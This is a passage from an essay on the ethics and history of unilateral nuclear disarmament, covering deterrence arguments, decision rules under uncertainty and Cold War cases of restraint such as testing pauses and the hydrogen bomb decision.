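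3. It goes on taking small steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. The steps vary in kind and place, and include scientific, economic and political measures.
4. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes larger risks. If the rival does not, the steps stay small.

Under Osgood's policy, the United States would always keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore accept a concession and give nothing in return, but it could not gain the power to dictate terms. This answered the objection that defeated most arguments for American disarmament, although it left in place the weapons that Fromm and Priestley most feared.

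A concession that is safe to make may not impress a rival. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger security, yet large enough to convince an adversary that something has changed. These aims conflict. Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) concludes from three later cases that a rival is more likely to reciprocate a step that involves a real sacrifice and is hard to reverse. A rival may dismiss a step that sacrifices less as propaganda. Osgood's answer was to keep taking small steps, because a long series is harder to explain away than a single gesture. However, a government has to keep its voters' support while it waits for the rival to respond.

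People also used the term "initiatives" for much larger changes. *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, a 1960 American working paper published by The Harvard Crimson, rejected deterrence and called for initiatives "by acts and not proposals", such as destroying thermonuclear weapons. Horowitz therefore distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965). President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests in 1963 resembled Osgood's method, though it is uncertain how much he owed to it. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled not hearing of the method until long afterwards.

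### Is it wrong to threaten a massacre?

Some Catholic philosophers objected to deterrence even if it worked. *Nuclear Weapons and Christian Conscience* (1961), which includes an essay by Elizabeth Anscombe, starts from the principle that deliberately killing innocent people is murder, whatever good may come of it. They argued that a nuclear attack on a city is such a killing. If an act is wrong, intending it is also wrong, even on a condition that one hopes will never arise. A government that sincerely threatens to destroy cities has that intention, so deterrence is wrong even if no one ever fires a missile.

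In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities as a crime against God and man, but it did not condemn deterrence outright. Pope John Paul II said in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. In Britain, Cardinal Hume accepted deterrence on similar terms the next year. He also condemned any use of nuclear weapons against civilians, and he admitted that the two positions seemed contradictory.

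The Oxford philosopher Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, examined two ways out of the contradiction. One was for a government to threaten only military and economic targets, so that civilian deaths would be an unwanted side effect. Kenny replied that such an attack on the Soviet bloc would still probably kill tens of millions of people. He cited a 1981 British exercise that assumed no bombs would fall on inner London. Researchers estimated that the attack in that exercise would kill five million people in and around the city.

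A government might instead bluff, keeping the weapons but secretly deciding never to use them. Kenny thought this was coherent, because retaliation after an attack comes too late to deter it. But a government that announced the decision might no longer deter anyone. Keeping the decision secret does not solve the moral problem, because submarine crews must still be willing to fire, so a prime minister who bluffs is asking thousands of other people to form the intention he rejects.

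The Catholic argument does not depend on any estimate of Soviet behaviour, so its supporters had to accept disarmament even if Soviet domination was the likely result. Someone who judges policies by their consequences will find that intolerable, since a nuclear threat might save far more people than it endangers. The argument also applies to more than British disarmers usually wanted to condemn. If threatening a massacre is wrong, it is hard to see how a country could innocently rely on an ally to make the threat, or how America could keep its retaliatory force while trying Osgood's method.

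### The Labour Party, 1960–61

The difference between renunciation and neutrality became the main issue in British politics. In 1958 Time reported that 70 Labour MPs supported a group that wanted Britain to refuse American missiles. Duncan Sandys, the Conservative defence minister, answered that nobody could launch the missiles without the British government's consent. In April 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, which would have been too easy to destroy on the ground. Labour's leaders then agreed that Britain should stop trying to be an independent nuclear power, but they wanted it to stay in NATO under American protection.

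That was not enough for the unilateralists. In October 1960, Labour's conference at Scarborough passed a resolution from the transport workers' union that rejected any defence policy based on threatening to use nuclear weapons. It passed by about 43,000 votes out of 6.5 million, most of which trade unions cast in blocks on behalf of their members. Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision. He argued that anyone who rejected nuclear weapons on principle would also have to support leaving NATO, because it would be hypocritical to condemn the bomb while relying on America's for protection.

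Britain could have followed Norway and Denmark, which belonged to NATO but refused to have nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime. But both countries still benefited from the American deterrent, and CND had decided in 1960 that Britain should leave NATO. Gaitskell was right about the principle behind the resolution, but not about everyone who voted for it.

Several unions changed sides over the following year. In October 1961 the conference rejected unilateralism by more than two to one, although it also voted against a base in Scotland for American submarines carrying Polaris missiles. By then the movement had split over tactics. Less than three weeks after the Scarborough vote, Russell had resigned as CND's president to lead the Committee of 100, which organised sit-down protests. In 1961, aged 89, he spent seven days in prison. The next year he called for 7,000 people to sit down outside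 the Air Ministry, but cancelled the protest for lack of support.

The movement did not persuade any nuclear power to disarm. In December 1962 Britain agreed to buy Polaris missiles for its own submarines, and the Labour government elected in 1964 kept them.

The disarmament movement had more success against nuclear testing. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that protests in many countries pushed governments towards the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* also credits the Pugwash conferences, meetings of scientists from both blocs that grew out of Russell's 1955 manifesto. These influences are hard to separate from the shock of the Cuban crisis and public alarm about fallout. Testing was also the issue on which the disarmers asked least of governments, since a state could stop atmospheric tests and keep all its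 weapons.

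## How should one choose between two disasters of unknown probability?

Twenty years after the British campaign, philosophers took up unilateral disarmament again and tried to work out what a person would have to believe about the two risks to support it. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, Lackey connects the revival of public interest with the first two years of Ronald Reagan's presidency, 1981 and 1982. The revival slightly puzzled professional strategists, he writes, because Reagan had done little more about weapons than confirm his predecessor's decision to put new missiles in Europe.

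Most of the students in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* thought all-out nuclear war would be worse for most of the world than Soviet domination, but they could not decide which policy to support based on that ranking alone.

### Expected loss

Since expected loss weights each disaster by its probability, we can compare two policies by looking only at how the probabilities change. Disarming alone has a lower expected loss than deterrence if:

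(fall in the chance of war) × (loss from war) > (rise in the chance of domination) × (loss from domination)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disarming would cut the chance of war from 10% to 4% and raise the chance of domination from 1% to 25%. War becomes 6 points less likely and domination 24 points more likely, so disarming is better only if war is more than four times as bad. Someone who thinks war three times as bad should keep the deterrent, and someone who thinks it five times as bad should give it up. The threshold changes a great deal with the estimates:

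| Chance of war | Chance of domination | Disarming is better if war is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 4% | 1% to 7% | as bad as domination |
| 10% to 4% | 1% to 13% | 2 times as bad |
| 10% to 4% | 1% to 25% | 4 times as bad |
| 5% to 4% | 1% to 25% | 24 times as bad |

In the last row, war is fairly unlikely under deterrence and disarming hardly reduces that risk, so only someone who thinks war is vastly worse than domination should disarm.

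A person who minimises expected loss gives no special weight to removing a danger completely. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that such a person values cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to zero as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%. Many people would value the first reduction far more. But American disarmament could not have cut the chance of nuclear war to zero, because other countries would still have had nuclear weapons.

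### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In 1980, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in the journal *Theory and Decision* that nobody could fill in these numbers reliably. He said governments faced "two-dimensional uncertainty". They had no trustworthy figures for how likely the outcomes were or how bad they would be, so they could not calculate an expected loss. But they could be confident that war was worse than domination, and that domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence.

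The usual rule for choosing without probabilities is **maximin**, which means picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If all-out war could happen only under deterrence, a government following maximin would have to disarm even if it thought the chance of war was one in a billion. If war could happen under either policy, the worst outcomes would be equally bad and maximin would not help the government choose. People do not live by this rule. Stefánsson points out that we would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, although a car might hit us.

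Kavka proposed the **disaster avoidance principle** instead. Under two-dimensional uncertainty, he argued, it is rational to choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". In the example above, the chance of one disaster or the other is 11% under deterrence (10 + 1) and 29% after disarming (4 + 25). Kavka's rule favours deterrence, even for someone who thinks war ten times as bad as domination. A real government would not know these percentages, but Kavka thought it could still judge that deterrence gave it the better chance of avoiding both disasters. He concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

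In *Deterrence, utility, and rational choice*, Bernard (1982) commented on Kavka's paper in the same journal. He had worked on utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. Measuring utilities better would supply only half of what Kavka thought was missing, because a government that knew war was exactly four times as bad as domination would still need to know how likely each was.

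A government that can only rank the probabilities may not be able to apply Kavka's rule either. McMahan points out that it is not enough for domination after disarmament to be more likely than war under deterrence. The government must also know that war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. If it is less likely, the same ranking can lead to opposite answers, as these invented figures show:

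| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| War under deterrence | 10% | 10% |
| Domination under deterrence | 3% | 3% |
| War after disarming | 2% | 1% |
| Domination after disarming | 12% | 11% |
| **Either disaster under deterrence** | **13%** | **13%** |
| **Either disaster after disarming** | **14%** | **12%** |

McMahan thought war after disarmament might well be the less likely of the two. Supporters of deterrence such as Nitze had themselves warned that small weaknesses in American forces might let the Soviet Union coerce the United States into surrender. Kavka could reply that these smaller risks hardly matter if domination after disarmament is far more likely than war under deterrence. But that comparison requires a rough estimate of the probabilities, and Kavka had meant his rule for people who could not make one.

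Kavka's rule also ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other. A patient who followed it would accept a 10% chance of death to avoid an 11% chance of losing a leg. Kavka limited the rule to people without reliable figures, so the patient's case does not refute him. But someone who cannot estimate the probabilities may still be confident, as people who feared human extinction were, that one disaster would be vastly worse than the other.

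*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) proves that some precautionary rules conflict with the very modest principle that, if everything else is equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible. Suppose two policies carry the same total chance of disaster, but war is the more likely disaster under the first and domination under the second. If war is worse, we should prefer the second policy, yet a rule that counts only the total treats them as equally acceptable. A defender of Kavka could use severity to break ties, but a government following that rule would still prefer a 28% chance of war to a 29% chance of domination.

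Kavka accepted that if nuclear war under deterrence is likely, avoiding disaster is "a rather forlorn hope", and reducing its severity matters more. He thought war was unlikely, and his defence of deterrence depended on that judgement, even though he had set out to do without numerical probabilities.

McMahan grants that Kavka's rule may be better in another kind of case, which the philosopher Robert McKim suggested to him. If domination after disarmament were almost certain, deterrence would be the only real hope of escaping both disasters. It might then be rational to keep the deterrent even if disarming would reduce the chance of war by nearly as much as it raised the chance of domination.

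Decision theorists have since developed rules for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single figure. Under one that Stefánsson describes, a person works out the expected result of each option under every probability in the range and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose war is five times as bad as domination, and count domination as a loss of 1:

| | Chance of war | Chance of domination | Expected loss |
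|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 2–10% | 1% | 0.11–0.51 |
| Disarming | 1–4% | 5–25% | 0.10–0.45 |

The worst figure for disarming is lower, so a cautious government should disarm. If someone persuades the government that the chance of domination might be as high as 40%, the worst figure for disarming rises to 0.60, and the government should keep its deterrent. The decision therefore depends on the most pessimistic estimate the government takes seriously.

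These arguments concern only consequences, so they do not answer the Catholic philosophers who thought it wrong to threaten a massacre even if the threat worked. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka rejected their principle that intending a wrong act is always wrong. He argued that intentions usually matter because people act on them, but an intention to retaliate can prevent the attack and so never be acted on. It might therefore be right to form the intention even though retaliating would be wrong. He accepted the strange consequence that a perfectly rational and good person could not form it, because such a person would know there were conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He limited the argument to cases where the risk of having to carry out the threat was small at most, so this defence of deterrence also depended on war being unlikely.

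### Lackey's fifteen-times test

Lackey thought he could reach a conclusion without knowing how likely war was. In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), which he summarises in *Immoral Risks* (1985), he compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely kind after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union does. He estimated that the first would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives are the main measure, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe it was.

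If the chance of a one-sided attack on a disarmed America were 30%, deterrence would be preferable only if it kept the chance of a two-sided war below 2%. Anyone who accepted Lackey's ratio and put the chance of a two-sided war above about 6.7% would have to prefer disarmament, even if they were certain that the Soviet Union would attack afterwards. Rendall (2007) recalls the description of nuclear weapons as a Faustian bargain, which makes war less likely but far more terrible if it comes, and Lackey's test gives a way to judge whether the bargain is worth making.

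But the test almost leaves out Soviet domination. If the Soviet Union forced a disarmed America to surrender without firing a missile, the death toll would be zero. Lackey says he considered blackmail and other effects elsewhere in "Missiles and Morals", but the fifteen-times figure doesn't include them. He also compared the most likely war under each policy, whereas expected deaths depend on the average over all possible wars. A small chance of a much larger war after disarmament could change the ratio considerably.

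In the summer of 1983, Kavka and the political scientist Russell Hardin both replied to Lackey in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which had published his article. Kavka, who already thought that disarming would make disaster more likely overall, explained his doubts about disarming unilaterally. Hardin compared unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament, an option missing from Lackey's test.

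Hardin also suggested two objections to McMahan that matter for Lackey's ratio. The first was that the Soviet Union might attack a disarmed America to stop it from rearming. McMahan answered that the attackers would have to destroy all of America's many nuclear reactors, and that the worldwide fallout from doing so would deter them. This answer seems too confident, since the attackers could delay rearmament considerably by destroying a few plants that made bomb material and assembled warheads.

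The other objection was that without American weapons to worry about, the Soviet Union might attack China. McMahan replied that American retaliation on China's behalf was extremely unlikely anyway, and that Soviet leaders would care more about their reputation. In 1969 they had cared enough about the American reaction to have a diplomat ask about it. By the 1980s China had its own nuclear weapons, so a two-sided nuclear war remained possible after American disarmament, a possibility Lackey's comparison does not count.

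Lackey's *Disarmament Revisited* (1983) answered both critics in the same volume. Two years later he restated the fifteen-times argument without changing the figure, but he had also begun to argue that deterrence was unfair. The five countries that practised it had about a third of the world's people, and the rest faced a risk they could not impose in return.

To show how large that risk was, Lackey compared it with driving. He supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers killed 20,000 people a year. At that rate, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as one nuclear winter. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last longer than that without a catastrophe. Probably nobody could, so deterrence was a larger threat to outsiders than American driving. But to show that disarmament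 was better, Lackey also needed to know how often a catastrophe would happen without deterrence.

### McMahan's argument for disarming

McMahan set out every step from his ranking of the disasters to his choice of policy. Having argued that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for the West and for everyone else, he continued, in condensed form:

2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
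3. Deterrence will probably prevent domination, but it carries a significant chance of nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
4. If the United States gave up nuclear weapons and relied on non-nuclear defence, war would become less likely and domination more likely, but the second change would not be significantly larger than the first.
5. The other bad effects of disarming would not be enough to outweigh the benefit.
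6. One policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, provided that the second change is not significantly larger than the first and that no other effects outweigh the benefit.
7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with non-nuclear defence is therefore better than present deterrence.

In support of premise 3, McMahan argued that each side was building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's, which gave both a reason to strike first. He also cited the race for new technology, false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and the fear and hatred that come from living under threat. A disarmed America could not strike first and would have no missiles for the Soviet Union to destroy. If the Soviet Union fired by accident, America could not turn the accident into a war by retaliating.

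The main objection to premise 5 was that the Soviet Union might feel freer to invade Western Europe with conventional forces. McMahan replied that NATO's European members had a much larger combined economy than the Soviet bloc, so with American help they could build forces strong enough to defeat an invasion. These countries could have afforded such forces, but McMahan did not show that their voters would have agreed to pay for them.

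Premise 4 is the weakest. McMahan admitted that the increase in the risk of domination was "a matter of speculation", but he found it hard to believe that this increase would be significantly larger than the fall in the risk of war. He expected Soviet leaders to hold back because America might rearm, other countries might build bombs, and a huge, hostile American population would be almost impossible to govern. The last reason applies much less to Western Europe, where Soviet troops were already nearby. Rearming also takes time, and a government with a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to bomb the factories before the new weapons were ready.

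The premise is even harder to defend if war under deterrence is unlikely. Suppose the chance of war over thirty years was only 2%. Disarming could reduce it by at most two points, so under premise 6 the chance of domination could rise by only slightly more, perhaps from 1% to 3% or 4%. That is a very small rise for a country that gives up its entire nuclear arsenal while its rival keeps thousands of weapons. If the chance of war was 30%, disarming might reduce it by 25 points, and premise 4 would be much easier to believe. McMahan conceded that if war under deterrence was very unlikely, there would be "little scope for reducing it" and plenty of scope for making domination more likely, so the argument might fail.

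He could have relied on expected loss instead of premise 6. If war were a thousand times as bad as domination, reducing the chance of war by one percentage point would justify almost any increase in the chance of domination. But so large a ratio is easy to defend only if one believes that war has a real chance of ending humanity's future and that domination would be temporary.

McMahan also defined nuclear war as the extensive use of nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union destroyed one or two cities to force America to surrender, he counted the deaths as part of the harm of domination. This is reasonable as long as domination then counts as a worse outcome, but it means part of the fall in the chance of "war" comes from how he classified Soviet attacks. Lackey counted a one-sided attack as the main danger of disarming, while McMahan counted it partly as domination, so their estimates of the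 chance of war can't be compared directly.

### Missing options and convenient probabilities

Comparing only present deterrence with complete disarmament creates a false dilemma. McMahan acknowledged this and suggested a third policy, **minimal deterrence**, in which the United States would keep the smallest arsenal sufficient to deter a nuclear attack and use it only for that purpose. If domination counts as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of 4, present deterrence and disarmament both have an expected loss of 0.41 in the first example. Minimal deterrence would have an expected loss of only 0.26 if it carried a 6% chance of war and a 2% chance of domination. Considering only the two disasters as outcomes can also create a false dilemma, as Hook had complained. In the first example, avoiding both is by far the most likely result under either policy.

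Lackey and Kavka also assign each policy a single fixed level of risk. But the danger under deterrence depended partly on which weapons a government built and how it used them. McMahan himself says that accurate first-strike missiles and false alarms made war more likely, and a government could address both without disarming. American restraint might also have made the Soviet Union less hostile, or more ambitious. McMahan suggested moving to minimal deterrence first, since the Soviet response would be evidence of how Moscow would respond to complete disarmament. Stefánsson describes the same approach in general terms, saying that when we don't know the probabilities, we can value options that let us change course as we learn more. A government that has reduced its arsenal can still reduce it further or rebuild it.

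Nobody had measured any of the probabilities, and each philosopher's estimates happened to support the policy he preferred. Kavka thought war under deterrence was unlikely and defended deterrence, while Lackey and McMahan thought it was likely enough to justify disarming. McMahan noticed the same pattern in the public debate, where opponents of nuclear weapons played down the Soviet threat and supporters described nuclear war as survivable. The estimates may all have been sincere, since a person who thinks war unlikely has a good reason to support deterrence, but a reader cannot easily tell whether the estimate or the policy came first. Lackey made his position easier to test by stating the ratio of probabilities at which he would have had to accept deterrence.

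## What happened when one side held back?

McMahan suggested that America could cut its arsenal and learn from the Soviet response. By the time he wrote, both superpowers had held back several times, usually on testing, and they did so again before the Cold War ended. These cases provide some evidence about the common objection that restraint lets a rival take the lead. In the most debated case, the United States considered holding back and decided against it.

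### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its committee of nine scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed the plan.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed the Super even though it gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Its members objected that the bomb would have no upper limit on its power and that using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a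 pledge not to build one. They thought it highly probable that Americans could detect a Soviet test from outside the Soviet Union, without inspectors.

Oppenheimer later tried to soften this, but according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded under questioning at his 1954 security hearing that the six had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash programme.

The committee's majority argued that if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively as a Super. While proposing to give up the Super, the committee recommended making more bomb material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and testing "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

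Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that an America without one would be a second-class power at best. Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. An official who was present recalled that the president asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. Truman did take the advice about bomb material, ordering increases in production in late 1949, October 1950 and January 1952 (Njolstad 1994, *In Search of Superiority*). But neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building hydrogen bombs, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. Its author believes they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

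### What would delay have cost?

Herbert York had built hydrogen bombs as director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested its intermediate bomb, with a yield of a few hundred kilotons, in August 1953, as it actually did. By then the United States would already have had the 500-kiloton fission-only bomb that it actually tested in November 1952.

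York thought the Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme with wider support than Truman's. It would also have had better computers and results from the boosted bomb to work with, so he expected it to succeed in about the same time or less. He then gave two versions of the Soviet side:

| | First American multi-megaton test | First Soviet multi-megaton test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
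| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been about five months behind. York argued that this would have mattered little, because a country typically needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of usable weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who discusses the article on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 200. The United States also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory.

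York's American dates are uncertain. In early 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam were finishing calculations for a test that the government had added in response to the Soviet bomb when they found the key idea, which was to use the fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel. Wellerstein doubts that we can simply move this discovery to a later date, because it came out of active work. If Americans had needed two more years to find it, the Soviet lead in the worst case would have been more than two years.

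The Soviet dates depend on how much Soviet scientists learned from the American test of November 1952. York thought the test showed them that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in a 1990 article, republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), that the debris may have revealed the need for strong compression. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Soviet scientists later said they had bungled their analysis of the American debris, and Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats the origin of the Soviet design as unsolved. York's first point, that the test showed a better design existed, is better supported, because a month after the test Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, was urging his scientists to hurry.

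York later went too far when he told the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) that without someone as determined as Teller, the design might have gone undiscovered for fifty years. Britain, China and France all had hydrogen bombs by 1968. Knowing that it could be done must have helped them, but fifty years is still hard to believe.

### Sakharov's answer

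Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1948 and later became the country's best-known dissident, rejected the committee's hopes. In a passage of his memoirs that EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* reproduces, he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from building the bomb. He believed they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and either way would have pressed on and exploited the mistake as soon as they could.

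Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in political decisions, but the known history of the Soviet programme supports him. Physics Today recounts that Beria sent a physicist to ask Niels Bohr about the superbomb in October 1945. The Soviet leadership ordered a study of the weapon in June 1948, well before the American debate. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, it formally ordered its scientists to build one, and Physics Today reports that Sakharov arrived at the secret weapons laboratory the following month. Truman's decision may therefore have added urgency to a Soviet programme that was already under way.

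York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He gave much less than an even chance to the hopeful outcome, in which both sides put off the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev could negotiate over it. Sakharov's evidence is often quoted against York, but it counts mainly against Fermi and Rabi's pledge. It doesn't show that restraint would have been dangerous, because that also depends on what Stalin's successors could have done with a few hydrogen bombs against thousands of American atomic bombs. American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, and it probably would have done the United States little harm.

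### Three pauses in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests and announced it would stop if others did. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped, while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The pause was informal. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. Moscow had promised not to test again unless the Western powers did.

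In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that testing would resume. Sakharov was the only person who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and damage international security. The government announced the decision on 30 August, citing French tests among its reasons, and exploded the first bomb two days later. More than fifty others followed in about two months, including a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists had been preparing while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready for a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

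The Soviet Union had exploited the pause, but it gained only a head start of some months in one kind of testing. The United States still had about eight times as many nuclear weapons in 1962. The political damage was greater, and in March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

Fifteen months later, on 10 June 1963, he offered one, announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This was safer than the earlier pause, because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away and American laboratories could go on testing underground. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty along the same lines, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August. A complete ban had failed because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and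 Khrushchev would accept no more than three.

Kennedy's step helped, but the circumstances were unusually good. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and both had just finished large series of tests. The step also required little sacrifice from the United States, which carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before.

Mikhail Gorbachev got a different response when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He extended the halt repeatedly, but Ronald Reagan's administration refused to join. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed its own tests and that America needed more to develop new weapons and check old ones. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could detect cheating. The United States carried out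 more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. It is hard to find any advantage the Americans gained over the Soviet Union in those eighteen months.

Sakharov, who had been sure that Stalin would exploit American restraint, came to think that Soviet restraint could work. In *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*, Drell quotes Sakharov's last interview before his death in 1989. Sakharov suggested that the Soviet Union declare a permanent halt to nuclear tests unless the world situation changed drastically, and he expected this to make it "politically necessary" for Western countries to respond. He thought the risk was acceptable because scientists could check a weapon by replacing its nuclear fuel with a passive material and testing everything else. His two opinions are compatible because Stalin, unlike Western leaders, did not have to answer to voters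 who might ask why he was not responding.

Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991. The next year Congress voted to suspend American testing, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

### Biological weapons, 1969–92

The clearest case of one side exploiting the other's restraint began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. Nixon's advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much military use, and that nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. They also worried that poorer countries might copy biological weapons because they were so cheap to make.

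The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines, developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. The wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western officials suspected a leak but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

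Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and assumed the Americans were cheating too. American double agents may have encouraged this belief by passing Moscow false reports of secret weapons research. The Soviet programme was already decades old by 1969, so Nixon's decision didn't create it, and keeping American germ weapons would probably not have ended it.

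The violation never allowed the Soviet Union to coerce the United States, partly because a government cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. But an accident with a contagious disease such as smallpox could have killed people in many countries, and American nuclear weapons could not protect against that.

### Tactical weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an agreement. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin continued them after the Soviet Union broke up.

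The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons, far faster than negotiators could have managed. Neither could inspect what the other had done, and Russia never published figures that outsiders could check, so nobody knows whether it kept all its promises. Both governments had reasons to act regardless of what the other did. They feared losing control of small, scattered weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. The Soviet army was also leaving Eastern Europe, so short-range American missiles in Germany could now reach few targets outside Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

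### Why the responses differed

| Restraint | Response | Could the other side see cheating? | What could cheating gain? | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958–61 | Reciprocated, then exploited | Mostly, except small underground tests | Some progress in weapon design | Large |
| American halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Reciprocated | Yes | Little, since underground tests continued | Large |
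| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Exploited | No | Little against a nuclear power | Large |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Ignored | Mostly | Some progress in weapon design | Large |
| American withdrawal of tactical weapons, 1991 | Reciprocated | Hardly | Little | Large |

Restraint was safer when cheating could be detected, but detection did not determine how the rival responded. Khrushchev went ahead with the 1961 tests even though everyone could see them, and both sides made the withdrawals of 1991, which hardly anyone could check. Detection mattered most after a rival had decided to cheat. The United States knew about the Soviet tests at once and could respond within weeks, but it took twenty years to learn the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

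The possible gain from cheating also doesn't reliably predict whether a rival will hold back, because the rival acts on its own estimate of that gain. American officials thought biological weapons nearly useless to a nuclear power, but Soviet officials spent heavily on them. The rival's interests better explain its response. Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1991 already wanted roughly what the Americans were proposing, while Reagan in 1985 wanted new weapons he could not develop without tests.

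The margin of safety was large every time, so it did not determine the response either. It did limit the damage, because even when a rival exploited the restraint in these cases, it did not gain a lead it could use to dictate terms. But since the margin was always large, we can't infer from these cases what would happen if two rivals were nearly equal and one of them stopped.

Five cases are also too few to support a rule, and a different selection might give a different result. Some of the labels are debatable. The pause of 1958–61, for example, could count as a success that lasted almost three years. Governments also tended to give up weapons they thought they could do without. Nixon's advisers saw little use for germ weapons, and by 1991 many American officers were glad to be rid of nuclear artillery. Governments usually built the weapons that seemed essential, as the hydrogen bomb did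 to Truman, so there are few examples of a country giving up something it believed it needed.

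## How did the Soviet threat compare with what was feared?

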